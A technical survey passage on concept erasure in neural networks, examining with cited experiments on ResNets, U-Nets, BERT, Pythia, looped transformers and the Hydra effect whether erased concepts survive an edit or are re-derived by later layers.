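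*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that removing the sentiment direction at every comma lowered a model's accuracy at classifying sentiment by 18%, nearly half of the direction's total effect on the task. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have gathered it from other words. An edit to only the emotional words would leave the sentiment at the commas if it came after the model had gathered it there.

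CLIP takes its final vector from the class token, an extra position that does not correspond to any part of the image. Gandelsman and colleagues found that the last four attention layers write most of the content that matters into this token, drawing it from the image positions. An eraser applied only to the class token before those layers would therefore miss most of that content.

### Removing one direction from every write

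Editing the stream after every block gave a final value of 0 in the example. The residual sum shows that this works for any number of blocks, and that the same result is possible by editing only the input and the writes. Let P = I − uuᵀ be the projection that removes u. Replace the input h(0) with Ph(0), and every write F(h(l)) with PF(h(l)). The input now has no component along u, and each block leaves that component unchanged:

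h(l+1)·u = h(l)·u + (PF(h(l)))·u = h(l)·u + 0

So if the stream has no component along u after l blocks, it has none after l+1, whatever the blocks compute. Applying the edit at all positions also covers attention, because an attention layer's output is one of the writes. Where a branch ends in a weight matrix and a bias, an engineer can multiply both by P once instead of editing the network while it runs.

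However, the guarantee covers only u. Suppose block 4 writes its 0.5 along another direction, w. If w is at right angles to u, then Pw = w and the entire write survives. If the angle is 60 degrees, 0.43 of the 0.5 survives. The stream has no component along u at any depth, yet a new probe after block 4 can still detect the tag. Researchers have measured such changes of direction from layer to layer in language models.

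The obvious remedy is to find a new direction at each layer, but editing every block's write is equivalent to editing the whole stream only if the direction stays the same. Suppose the tag lies along u up to block 4 and along w after block 5. The earlier blocks may already have written something along w. Removing w only from block 5's write leaves this in the stream, so clearing it requires removing w from the whole stream after block 5.

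### Inside a ResNet block or after it

Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, studied these questions in an 18-layer image network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network's ordinary blocks follow the original ResNet design, and the skip connection contains a convolution in blocks that halve the resolution. A follow-up, *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025), names three points in a block: In (what the skip connection delivers), Pre (the branch's output) and Post (the sum after the ReLU). An edit at Pre does not change the information the skip connection delivers at In.

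An edit at Pre would miss more in some channels than in others, where a channel is one coordinate of the activation across all grid positions. For each channel, Longon generated one image that strongly activates In and another that strongly activates Pre, and compared how strongly Post responded to each. In some channels the input's feature passed through almost unchanged, in others the branch's feature replaced it, and the rest mixed the two. Ordinary blocks contained a range of these behaviours, except for the network's last block, where replacement dominated in every channel. Replacement also dominated in the blocks that halve the resolution.

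In the ordinary blocks before it, channels that passed their input through had smaller weights at the end of the branch, so editing the branch's output there would do little to remove the feature. Even where a block replaces a feature, the old one may remain, because Longon found that the input's and the branch's features had largely converged in the last block. These comparisons used generated images, not labelled artifacts, so they don't show what share of a hospital tag would bypass an edit.

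The ReLU at the end of the block can also bring u back. Suppose there are two channels and u points equally along both. After u is removed, the two values have the form (a, −a), for example (1, −1). The ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which has a component of 0.71 along u. If the size of a differs between tagged and untagged films, the tag has returned even though no branch wrote it back. In an original ResNet, an eraser should therefore come after the ReLU, and removing u from every write doesn't keep the stream free of u.

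### Long skips in DenseNet and U-Net

Other image networks have skip connections that span many layers. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, introduced DenseNet, which consists of several dense blocks. Within a block, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers side by side instead of added together:

x_l = H_l([x₀, x₁, …, x_{l−1}])

In DenseNet-121, the third dense block has 24 layers, and the last one receives 24 separate sets of features. Editing the output of one earlier layer changes one of those sets. Editing everything that layer 12 receives doesn't stop the original features from reaching later layers, because layer 13 receives them directly.

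Trained networks appear to use their long skip connections. Huang and colleagues trained a 40-layer DenseNet and averaged the size of the weights that each layer gave to the outputs of earlier layers. Deep layers gave weight to many earlier outputs, including very early ones, though the size of a weight is only a rough measure of how much a layer depends on an input. These connections stay within a dense block. Between blocks, all information passes through a *transition layer*, which applies a convolution and reduces the resolution. DenseNet-121 has three transition layers, and no skip connection can carry information past an edit to the output of one.

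*U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) describes a network for outlining structures in biomedical images, in which information can reach the output without passing through the narrowest point. The first half of the network shrinks the image in four steps, and the second half enlarges it in four. At each enlarging step, the second half also receives a copy of the features that the first half computed at the matching resolution. If someone erases an artifact, such as a metal token, at the narrowest point, all four copies bypass the edit, and the earliest copy still has enough detail to show the token's outline.

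*Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the same problem in a network designed to compress its input 64-fold. A full set of skip connections would let the second half bypass the compression entirely, so the network has only two, from features already compressed 4-fold and 16-fold. You can't simply remove connections from a trained U-Net, because its second half has learned to rely on them. Erasing the information requires editing the narrowest point and every copy the skip connections carry, with a separate eraser for each.

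### Deleting whole blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested how much a residual network depends on any one block. Data can go through a block's branch or around it, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ routes from input to output. Deleting one branch removes half of these routes. A network without skip connections has only one route, which passes through every layer.

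"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" (Veit et al., 2016) tested a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10, by deleting the branch of one block at a time without retraining. Performance changed noticeably only when the deleted branch was in a block that reduces the resolution, and even then the change was modest. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet was about as robust as the smaller one. In a 15-layer VGG, which has no skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced performance to chance (10% accuracy). The 54-block network's error rose from 6.1% when intact to about 20% with 10 branches deleted, and its performance dropped severely with 20 deleted.

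Counting the routes does not show how much of a tag travels along each one. Branches are nonlinear, so F₂(x + F₁(x)) generally does not equal F₂(x) + F₂(F₁(x)), and the routes do not make separate contributions that can be added up. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) proves an exact sum over paths for gradients, but gradients describe the effect of very small changes, and removing a concept is usually a larger change.

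Deleting a branch removes all of its output but leaves the rest of the stream in place. The ResNet results therefore suggest that erasing an artifact from a single branch's output will often have little effect. But Veit and colleagues did not test concept erasure, and their deletion tests measured only classification performance. Performance might have held up because the skip connections carried the necessary features, or because other blocks wrote similar ones. If an erased artifact returned, the first mechanism would be a bypass and the second could be re-derivation.

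The collapse of VGG doesn't show that the information was gone either, because deleting a layer gives the next one a kind of input it never received in training, and this alone could ruin the output. Projecting out one direction is a much milder change. In a network like VGG, which has no skip connections, information can't bypass an edit to a layer's whole output.

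## Probing later layers after a single-layer edit

Researchers can test whether an erased concept returns by editing one layer, running the rest of the network, and training new probes on the later layers. They have done this mainly in language models.

### Part of speech in BERT

Elazar and colleagues ran this test on the 12 layers of BERT. They removed a concept from one layer with INLP, let the remaining layers process the edited activations, and trained a new probe on each of those later layers. They tested coarse part of speech, named-entity type (such as person or place), and the starts and ends of phrases. They left out concepts such as grammatical dependency, because removing them deletes most of the dimensions.

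Their stopping rule for INLP also serves as a check on the edited layer. They ran INLP until a new linear classifier scored within one percentage point of the majority guess on held-out text. The most common part of speech accounts for 31.76% of words, so after the edit a linear probe at that layer labeled less than 33% of them correctly.

When BERT could see every word of the sentence, probes on later layers could still recover much of the part-of-speech information after early edits. Without an edit, probes scored above 80% at every layer. Editing one of the first seven layers lowered scores on later layers by 5.72 to 12.69 points, so probes there were still at least 67% accurate and kept roughly three quarters or more of their advantage over always guessing the most common tag. Edits in the upper layers lowered scores by 16.57 to 46.39 points. The other three concepts were also harder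 to recover after late edits.

Re-derivation would produce this pattern. A visible word largely determines its part of speech, and INLP targets only the directions that encode the part of speech. If the edited vector still identifies the word as "table", a later layer can infer that it is probably a noun. An early edit leaves more layers that can make this inference.

Some information could also have bypassed the edit through the special tokens that BERT adds to the text, such as a marker between sentences. Elazar and colleagues did not edit these tokens because they had not used them to fit INLP, and attention can carry information from them to the words. To explain so much recovery, though, a few special tokens would have to hold the parts of speech of many individual words, which seems unlikely.

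The results don't include figures for deleting random directions. This omission matters more for the late edits than for the early ones, because some of the 46-point loss after late edits could be ordinary damage from deleting many directions. Such damage can't explain the high accuracy after early edits, since it can't restore part-of-speech information.

### Why masked words behave differently

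The trend reversed when a placeholder replaced the word in BERT's input and the probe had to identify the missing word's part of speech from the placeholder's vector. In this setup, early edits caused the lasting drops in accuracy. After an edit at layer 2, probes on all later layers scored 32.7% to 42.1%, at most about 10 points better than always guessing the most common part of speech. Without an edit, a probe at the end of the network scored 84.40%.

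Elazar and colleagues leave the reversal to further research. One possible explanation, inferred from how BERT works and which they did not test, is that the placeholder has no word to look up. Its input vector depends only on its position, so all information about the missing word has to come from the surrounding words through attention. An edit at layer 2 may remove the first clues before later layers can combine them into a guess. In the upper layers, the vector already encodes likely words. If a late edit removes "noun" but leaves "table or chair", the next layers can recover the part of speech from those words, as they do for a visible word.

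This explanation assumes that the edit also removed the clues from the neighbours. Otherwise, attention could collect them again after layer 2. The edit probably did remove them, since the description exempts only the special tokens. But the projection came from the vectors of placeholders, so applying it to ordinary words may have caused unrelated damage. The kind of damage that random edits cause is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because edits near layer 3 also hurt the prediction of masked words more than random edits did.

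The masked results don't support a general rule about where to edit. Part of speech and named entities were harder to recover after early edits. Phrase starts were harder to recover after late edits, and phrase ends after either early or late edits. Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes of the masked and unmasked effects, because the number of deleted dimensions differed.

An X-ray film is more like the visible word than the placeholder, because the metal token and the other signs of the hospital are in the image from the start, and a network can compute the tag from them at several depths. Strong recovery after an early edit is therefore plausible for X-rays, but these experiments did not test images or artifacts.

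### A memorization signal in Pythia-70M

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, removed just one direction from Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model with 70 million parameters. The concept they targeted was whether the model had memorized a text. For example, given the opening of the MIT software licence, the model can continue it almost word for word.

Each of seven memorized texts was paired with an unmemorized paraphrase in the same style. A linear probe was trained on the activations from six pairs and tested on the seventh, so it could not succeed by recognising a particular text. Each text was run with 24 different neutral openings in front of it to vary the activations.

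Such a probe may still succeed because any two sets of differently worded texts are somewhat easy to tell apart. Rupa and Andy therefore trained other probes to distinguish two sets of unmemorized paraphrases and subtracted these probes' accuracy. They call the difference the gap, which is meant to isolate what memorization adds.

In the unedited model, the gap was largest at depth four (+0.643). Projecting out the probe's direction there reduced it to +0.161. The gap partly persisted at depth five and partly recovered by depth six. Its mean over the six layers fell from +0.323 to +0.193.

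An edit at depth four can't affect depths one to three, so the whole decline in these averages comes from depths four to six. The six-layer mean fell by 0.130, which is a total of 0.78 across the six layers. Depth four lost 0.48 of that, so depths five and six lost about 0.30 between them, or an average of 0.15 each.

Rupa and Andy conclude that later layers re-derive the signal, but the edit did not fully remove it at the edited layer. A quarter of the gap remained at depth four, and skip connections carried the remainder to the next layers, which needed only to amplify it. In another test on the same model, four directions had to be removed, with a new probe after each removal, before the probe's accuracy fell below 0.55. The single-direction experiment therefore shows what a network does with a weakened signal, but provides little evidence about what happens after a signal is fully removed.

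The mean gap is also a poor measure of what training contributed. A Pythia-70M with random weights had a mean gap of +0.188, almost the same as the trained model after the edit. The random model's gap was largest at depth one (+0.327) and had vanished by depth six, where the trained model had a gap of +0.241 before the edit. Recovery is therefore best measured in the deeper layers.

The edit hardly affected recitation. The model's typical probability for each token of the memorized texts fell by 5% to 11%. This evidence is limited because it comes from seven texts in one small model, and memorization is a property of the whole text, unlike an artifact such as the hospital tag. Still, with artifacts too, projecting out one probe's direction may leave a good part of the concept behind.

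### Concept directions that rotate with depth

An eraser fitted at one layer may target the wrong direction a few layers later. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured how much concept directions change across layers in 29 language models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each of 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and urgency, the study used about 250 pairs of texts. One text in each pair expresses the concept and the other is meant not to. The concept's direction at a layer is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of texts, scaled to length one.

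The distance between the two averages, relative to the spread within each group, rises and falls with depth. In *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), Henry calls the stretch of layers around each peak a concept allocation zone. A concept had an average of 2.21 zones per model.

Directions changed a great deal between the first and last layer of a zone. The mean cosine between the first-layer and last-layer directions was 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees, where a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The cosine was below 0.1 in 15.4% of the combinations of concept and model.

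Noise in the estimates explains little of this rotation at the peak layers. When Henry estimated the same direction from two separate halves of the pairs, the cosine between the two estimates averaged 0.970 across seven models. Estimates at the start of a zone are probably noisier, but Henry did not measure their agreement. The average rotation also depends on how the method divides the network, since directions have fewer layers over which to rotate in a narrow zone.

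Suppose tagged and untagged films differ by 1 along u at the start of a zone, and later layers don't cancel this difference. For the cosine to fall to 0.285, those layers must add a difference of about 3.4 at right angles to u. Erasing u at the start removes the difference of 1. Whether the difference of 3.4 still appears depends on whether the later layers compute it from u or from something else, such as how the hospital crops its films. We can't tell which from the rotation in an unedited model.

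Henry also projected out the concept's direction at one layer of the models. This reduced the separation between the groups by 66.3% on average, so about a third of it survived or returned. Projecting out a random direction reduced the separation by 0.07%.

For concepts with more than one zone, Henry then tried every combination of zones in three models. The deepest zone was the most effective single place to edit in 40 of 42 cases, but no single edit came close to removing the whole signal in any model. Editing all the zones at once beat the best single edit in 13 of 16 cases in Qwen2.5-7B, but in none of the 26 cases in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. This may be because all the directions came from the unedited model. Once an early edit has changed the activations, a stored direction may no longer fit at a later layer. Concept scrubbing avoids this mismatch by fitting each eraser on activations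 that the earlier erasers have changed.

The results of the two studies don't fit a simple rule for choosing a layer. Henry reports that in Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, edits at different layers past a certain zone suppressed a concept about equally, while in Qwen and Gemma models the choice of layer mattered more. The first three families are also older, so any of several design differences could be the cause.

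The deepest zone's advantage may be due to its position alone. As Henry points out, projecting out the difference of the means removes the measured separation at the edited layer by construction, so only the effect on later layers is informative. Very little computation follows an edit near the end of the network. A corrected control supports this reading. Henry compared the layers just past each zone with the same number of other layers at similar depths, and the layers just past the zones did better in 53.3% of cases, which is no better than chance.

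All these figures come from the second versions of the studies, published in August 2026, in which Henry withdrew several claims. The first version of *Geometric Evolution Maps* had reported an advantage of 32.5 percentage points for the layers just past the zones over a control at similar depth, but the control edited one layer while the main condition usually edited several. Henry also withdrew claims that the results depended on model size and type of attention. The revised *Concept Allocation Zone* study confirms none of the seven predictions Henry had published before the analysis, including the prediction that the middle of a zone is the best place to edit. Henry, an independent researcher, wrote both studies and used much of the same method in each, so their agreement is not a replication.

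### When the concept never left the edited layer

Someone who probed only the later layers of Gemma-2-2B, one of these models, could mistake a concept that survived the edit for one that those layers had recomputed. Henry reports that a linear probe distinguished the two groups of texts with an AUC of 0.948 before the edit and 0.95 after it. The same kind of edit in GPT-2 lowered the AUC from 0.995 to 0.64. The 250 pairs were too few to estimate Gemma's directions reliably, since two halves of the data gave directions with a cosine of only 0.760.

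Edits that remove a trained probe's direction have the same problem. When Jiang trained new probes after such edits, they were nearly always as accurate as the originals. In one small transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, the original and new probes both scored 100% at the first layer. When a concept has several values and the probe uses several directions, deleting all of them did not solve the problem either.

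The original probe fails after such an edit, which can make the edit look successful. A drop in the model's performance can mislead too. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced models' accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe lost no accuracy. If the activation holds two copies of a concept and the edit removes the one the model relies on, the model fails, but a probe can still read the other copy.

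Some edits miss the concept because of how the probe's weights are rescaled. Researchers often train a probe on coordinates rescaled to vary equally, then convert its weights back to the original scale. The conversion divides each weight by how much its coordinate varies, so coordinates that barely vary can dominate the direction. In a pretrained Mamba model, which updates a running state instead of using attention, Jiang found that activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one. Deleting that direction lowered performance by 0.02%, while deleting a larger subspace found by INLP eliminated most of the model's performance on the task.

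This objection applies to the three earlier experiments to different degrees. Rupa and Andy removed a single probe direction and left a quarter of the gap in place. Henry removed the difference of the means, which works only as well as the estimate of that difference. The objection applies less to Elazar and colleagues' experiment, because INLP keeps training new probes until they fail. Even INLP needs checking, though, because on the bracket task new probes still scored 31% to 45% when Jiang reached the limit of 100 directions, against 9.1% for chance.

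Jiang also shows why the random control has to come from the same experiment. Removing 100 random directions reduced above-chance performance by 31% to 64% in models on the bracket task, but removing similar numbers reduced it by at most 2.4% in models that track whether a string has an odd number of ones. For the bracket task, removing 32 directions gave a more informative comparison. The loss was 56% to 83% with INLP's directions and 1% to 28% with random ones.

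### A design that separates survival from re-derivation

To distinguish the two explanations, an experiment has to follow the concept from the edited layer onward. For the hospital tag, it could run as follows:

1. Fit an eraser at layer k on one set of films. Apply it to the whole activation at every grid position, after the skip connection's addition and any ReLU that follows, so that nothing bypasses it.
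2. Run other films through the edited network and train a new probe at layer k on the edited activations. Test the probe on films that played no part in fitting it or the eraser.
3. Train and test a new probe in the same way at each later layer.
4. Repeat the whole procedure without an edit, and with several random subspaces of the same dimension.

The result at each layer is easiest to compare as a share of the unedited probe's advantage:

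R = (accuracy after the edit − majority guess) / (accuracy without the edit − majority guess)

Suppose half the films carry the tag and a probe on the unedited network scores 98% at every layer. After the edit, a new probe scores 52% at layer k and 86% at layer k+3. R, the share of the original above-chance accuracy that remains, rises from 0.04 to 0.75, which suggests that later layers re-derived the tag. If the new probe had already scored 84% at layer k, R would rise only from 0.71 to 0.75, and most of the tag would have survived the edit.

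| New probe at layer k | New probes at later layers | Later probes after a random edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeed | Succeed | Later layers re-derived the tag |
| Succeeds | Succeed | Succeed | The eraser left the tag in place |
| Fails | Fail | Succeed | The edit made the tag unreadable to linear probes in later layers too |
| Fails | Fail | Fail | General damage may have hidden the tag |

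The BERT experiment on visible words comes closest to this design because it covered both the edited layer and later ones, though it mainly lacks random edits. Jiang used random subspaces and new probes but tested the edited layer and the final task, not the layers in between. Henry compared concept directions with random ones but measured the separation between groups instead of training new probes throughout the network.

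A nonlinear probe at layer k would make the first row of the table more convincing. If it finds the tag where the linear probe fails, layer k still holds information from which later layers could recompute the tag. If both probes fail but the tag appears in later layers, the experimenter should look for a bypass, although a stronger probe might still find the tag at layer k.

For the comparison to be valid, the probe and the edit must use the activation at exactly the same point in the block. Jiang warns that for Pythia-type models, common software returns the last layer's activation after a final normalisation, while an edit usually acts before it. A probe with accuracy far below chance has also detected the information. After training Pythia-70M to hide its memorization signal at several depths, Rupa and Andy found a probe with zero accuracy on new texts, so reversing its answers would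 have made it right every time.

Artifacts, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, need one more check because they predict the label. The diagnosis is usually easier to decode from later layers of an X-ray classifier, and it helps predict the hospital when one hospital has far more pneumonia cases. A probe for the tag could therefore improve from layer k to layer k+3 even if no layer recomputes the tag. Training and testing separate probes on films with pneumonia and films without it would remove most of this effect.

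## Measuring recovery in the model's output

A probe can show that an erased concept is back at a later layer, but not that the model uses it there. To test this, researchers erase the concept at an early layer and compare the model's answers with and without the edit. The answers would stay much the same if later layers re-derived the concept, but also if the edit removed a copy that the model never used. Most of the difficulty is in telling these two cases apart.

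### Erasing part of speech from one layer of BERT

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated Elazar and colleagues' part-of-speech experiment with their own eraser and measured how well BERT could still name each word when every word was visible. Each run edited a single layer, so comparing the runs shows how much the choice of layer matters.

With LEACE, edits before layer 8 changed BERT's accuracy and loss only mildly, and the largest drop came from the edit at layer 11 of 12. With INLP, the largest drop came at layer 6. Belrose and colleagues caution that the INLP drop is hard to attribute to the loss of part-of-speech information, because INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17. Their random control removed only 18 dimensions, too few to test whether the size of the INLP edit caused the drop.

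Elazar and colleagues had removed as many random directions as INLP did and subtracted the damage this caused. Measured this way, the loss for visible words also peaked at layer 11, at 40.99 points, and the loss for named entities peaked at the same layer, at 31.09 points. The peak at layer 6 was therefore probably mostly ordinary damage, although the two studies used different sets of tags.

Belrose and colleagues take their result to suggest that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. But if later layers can repair an early edit, the early layers will look unimportant even if the model relies on them.

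### Rebuilt, or never used

Some of the evidence suggests that BERT rebuilds the erased information. After early edits, probes recovered most of the part-of-speech information for visible words but little for hidden ones. BERT's answers followed the same pattern. Early edits hardly hurt them when the word was visible, but when a placeholder hid it, edits around layer 3 and at layer 12 hurt them most. If BERT did not use its early copies, it would be unclear why the two measures agree.

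The late peak is also evidence that later layers restore erased information. Since erasing at layer 11 does harm, BERT must use something there that the eraser removes. If an early edit had removed that information permanently, it would also be missing at layer 11, and accuracy would fall about as much. Accuracy falls much less, so the layers in between must have restored the information. This argument assumes that the eraser removes the same information at both depths, but near the output it may also remove features that identify particular words and only correlate with part of speech.

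To name a visible word, BERT needs only the word's identity, which also largely determines its part of speech. Layers 6 to 10 may compute part of speech from that identity, whether or not a linear probe can already decode it at layer 5. If so, an edit at layer 5 would remove a copy of the part-of-speech information that no later layer uses.

BERT holds copies of this kind. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) reports edits to BERT's information about whether a verb is inside a relative clause, which matters for choosing the verb's singular or plural form. A probe could read this information well at every layer, but the edits changed BERT's error rate as expected only in layers 5 to 8.

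An edit's effect can also depend on its layer, because attention moves information between words. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), BERT had to match a word to a singular or plural noun. Erasing number at the noun hurt performance only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the other word hurt only after layer 9. An edit to the noun at layer 10 does no harm because the number information has already moved to the other word, not because any layer rebuilds it.

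In both accounts of the mild early effect, later layers compute part of speech from the word. The accounts differ on whether those layers would have done so without the early edit. In either case, the edit fails to remove the concept from the model.

### Erasing when almost nothing follows

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, provide a reference point for how large a drop to expect if no layer can rebuild the concept. They followed the main experiment of Elazar and colleagues, which edits BERT's final activations, so only the word-prediction step comes after the edit. They compared INLP and LEACE with *mean projection*, which removes, for each class, the difference between its mean and the mean of everything else.

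The unedited model predicted 94.12% of visible words correctly. The table shows the model's accuracy after each edit, with the accuracy after an equal number of random projections in parentheses.

| Concept erased | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
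| Grammatical dependency | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |

Erasing coarse part of speech with LEACE at the end of the network, where no later layer could repair the edit, lowered accuracy by about four points. Little recovery is therefore needed to explain a small drop after an early LEACE edit. Fine part of speech would be a better test, because erasing it at the end lowers accuracy by 23 points. If accuracy stayed near 94% after an early edit, some later layer would almost certainly have supplied the missing information.

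INLP's results for the other two concepts are weak evidence of what BERT uses, because INLP needed more than 760 projections for each, and the same number of random projections did even more harm. The result for fine part of speech contradicts the original study, in which INLP removed 585 directions and the random control left accuracy at 56.47%.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also added the correct labels back to the edited activations and retrained the output step. After mean projection or LEACE, accuracy rose to between 96.6% and 96.8% for all three concepts. After INLP, it reached only 87.1% for grammatical dependency, so INLP had removed other information that the labels could not replace. The higher figures exceed the unedited 94.12% because adding labels and retraining improve accuracy even when nothing has been removed. Elazar and colleagues had found that these changes add 3 to 4 points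 in that case.

The loss of accuracy also differs between kinds of words, which the average does not show. Erasing coarse part of speech with LEACE lowered accuracy on determiners, such as "the", by 68 points, but did not lower it on nouns or verbs. The reported results come from a single run, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues saw similar results when they repeated some of the experiments.

### Following a swap through Ouro's four loops

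Recovery is easier to observe in a model that produces a provisional answer several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studied Ouro, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each text through the same 48 layers four times. Ouro's developers trained it to predict the next word at the end of every loop, so applying the output layer after each loop gives the model's current best answer.

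Wang and Reid did not train probes to find concept directions. For each layer they computed

J = E[∂h_t / ∂h_v]

where h_v is the activation at that layer and h_t is the activation at the end of the loop. This matrix records how a small change in h_v changes h_t, averaged over 1,000 text samples. If e is the output layer's vector for the word "Italy", then Jᵀe, scaled to length one, is the direction at that layer which most raises the score of "Italy" at the loop's end.

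They then chose prompts whose answer depends on an intermediate concept, such as a country. They moved the activation's component from the original concept's direction to a new concept's direction, at every token position in the middle layers of a loop. This swap succeeded if the model gave the answer that fits the new concept. When they held the swap through loops 2, 3 and 4, it succeeded in 38% of 192 trials. When they made it in only one loop, it succeeded in 21% of trials for loop 2, 29% for loop 3 and 25% for loop 4.

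The low rates at loops 2 and 4 have different causes, since no loop runs after the fourth. To separate these causes, Wang and Reid recorded how the original and new answers ranked among all possible next words at the end of each loop. In the unedited model, the original answer usually reached rank 1 by the end of loop 2.

In the failed trials with a swap in loop 2 alone, the new answer climbed to a median rank of 7 by the end of that loop. By the end of loop 4 it had dropped to 44, and the original answer was back at rank 1. The swap had taken effect and the later loops undid it, as expected under re-derivation.

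In the failed trials with a swap in loop 4 alone, the original answer already ranked first when the loop began, and the swap raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. The swap came too late to displace an answer established over the previous three loops. A swap in loop 3 is limited both because the original answer is already partly established and because one later loop can undo the swap. In the successful trials with a swap in all three loops, the original answer ended at a median rank of 294.

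The results also depended heavily on the kind of concept. Wang and Reid ran 48 trials for each of four kinds, and the table shows how many succeeded.

| Loops with the swap | Countries | Months | Animals | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

For countries, editing one loop worked almost as well as editing three, so later loops rarely undid the swap. Nearly all the benefit of editing three loops came from months and animals. The directions for different months are more alike than those for different countries (average cosines of 0.67 and 0.36), which may explain why months were harder to swap. But the directions for animals have an average cosine of 0.39, close to that for countries, so similarity can't be the full explanation.

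These ranks measure only the model's answer. They show that the later loops returned to the original answer, but not whether those loops first restored the original month or animal inside the network.

### Deleting one direction or ten

An eraser deletes a concept instead of replacing it, so Wang and Reid also projected out the direction of the concept the prompt depends on. They used 42 prompts that Ouro had answered correctly. Deleting the direction in loops 2 to 4 left 30 answers correct, and deleting it in loop 4 alone left 32. Deleting it in loop 2 alone changed no answers. Deleting the direction of an unrelated word also changed no answers, even in all three loops.

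Wang and Reid attribute the result at loop 2 to re-derivation. As with BERT, the alternative is that Ouro does not use this direction in loop 2. The deletions in loop 4 make re-derivation more plausible because they show that the concept matters by then, which requires it to be present. But Wang and Reid report no ranks for the deletions, so the deletions are weaker evidence than the swaps.

They then deleted the ten word directions that together best reconstruct the activation at each layer and position. The later loops had made up for the loss of one direction, but they could not make up for the loss of these ten. Deleting them in loop 2 alone left only 6 of the 42 answers correct, and deleting them in loop 4 alone left none. Deleting the directions of ten random words in loops 2 to 4 still left 37 correct.

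The ten directions capture whatever is prominent in the activation, which can include the answer itself and other parts of the prompt, so this experiment does not test a more thorough erasure of the same concept. By construction, erasing these directions also removes more of the activation than erasing the random ones. The experiment shows that recovery has limits, but not how many directions must be erased to stop a single concept from returning.

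The same pattern appeared in a version of Ouro trained further on reasoning. The model kept 97% of its correct answers when one direction was deleted in loop 2, and 11% when ten were deleted.

### Feeding the input back in

In Huginn, the other looped model that Wang and Reid tested, information can bypass an edit. Two layers first encode the input, a core of four layers then runs 16 times, and two final layers produce the output. Each run of the core receives both the state left by the previous run and the original encoding of the input.

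A concept such as the country in a riddle stays readable through all 16 runs. The state may store it, or the core may keep recomputing it from the input. To find out which, Wang and Reid changed the encoding partway through without altering the state. If the state stored the concept, a late change to the encoding should matter little.

They first cut the encoding off from the eighth run onward. Until then, the answer the model was working towards had a median rank of 11. One run after the cut, its median rank had fallen to 2,749, and it soon reached about 40,000, which is no better than chance. Reducing the encoding to a quarter of its strength for only the last four runs changed the model's next word on all eight test prompts.

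A model may fail without its usual input because it has never run that way, so cutting the input is weak evidence on its own. Wang and Reid therefore replaced the encoding with that of another prompt, which gives the core a normal input. They used three pairs of prompts that differed in one word and started the replacement at various runs. The output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the replacement started after 12 of the 16 runs. The old answer faded within about two runs.

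An eraser applied to Huginn's state would therefore have about two runs to affect the output before the unedited input replaced what it had removed. Wang and Reid's deletion experiments support this. Editing near the end of the recurrence had the same effect as editing throughout, while editing only an earlier stretch preserved all 28 correct answers. Deleting ten directions in that earlier stretch still preserved 27. A wider early edit did lasting harm in Ouro but not in Huginn, because Huginn receives the input again by a path that the edit does not cover. An owner would have to erase the concept from the encoding as well.

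Both sets of results have limits. Wang and Reid tested one pretrained model of each design, so the differences between Ouro and Huginn could come from training or size rather than how they loop. The matrix J is a linear average over many texts. It represents only concepts that correspond to a single token, becomes unreliable over long distances, and can't detect content that isn't currently influencing the next word. The models also needed the tested concepts, such as countries and months, to answer correctly, which isn't true of an artifact.

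### Deleting a layer or an attention head

Answers also survive when researchers delete whole components instead of directions. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is the amount the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted word, with everything else held fixed. The *total effect* is the change in that score when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let later layers recompute.

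In most layers, the total effect of deleting the layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect the opposite, because deleting a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. But when McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than it had in the intact model. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads. It occurred even though the model was trained without randomly switching off components.

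Later MLP layers, which process each position separately, also contributed to the recovery. Many of them normally lower the score of the word that the attention layers are promoting, but they lowered it less after an attention layer was removed. In the middle of the network, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the lost score.

Later layers responded either by raising the score more or by lowering it less, and the balance between these two effects changed with depth. At layer 23 of 32, the output recovered because MLP layers lowered the score less than before, which made up almost all of the response.

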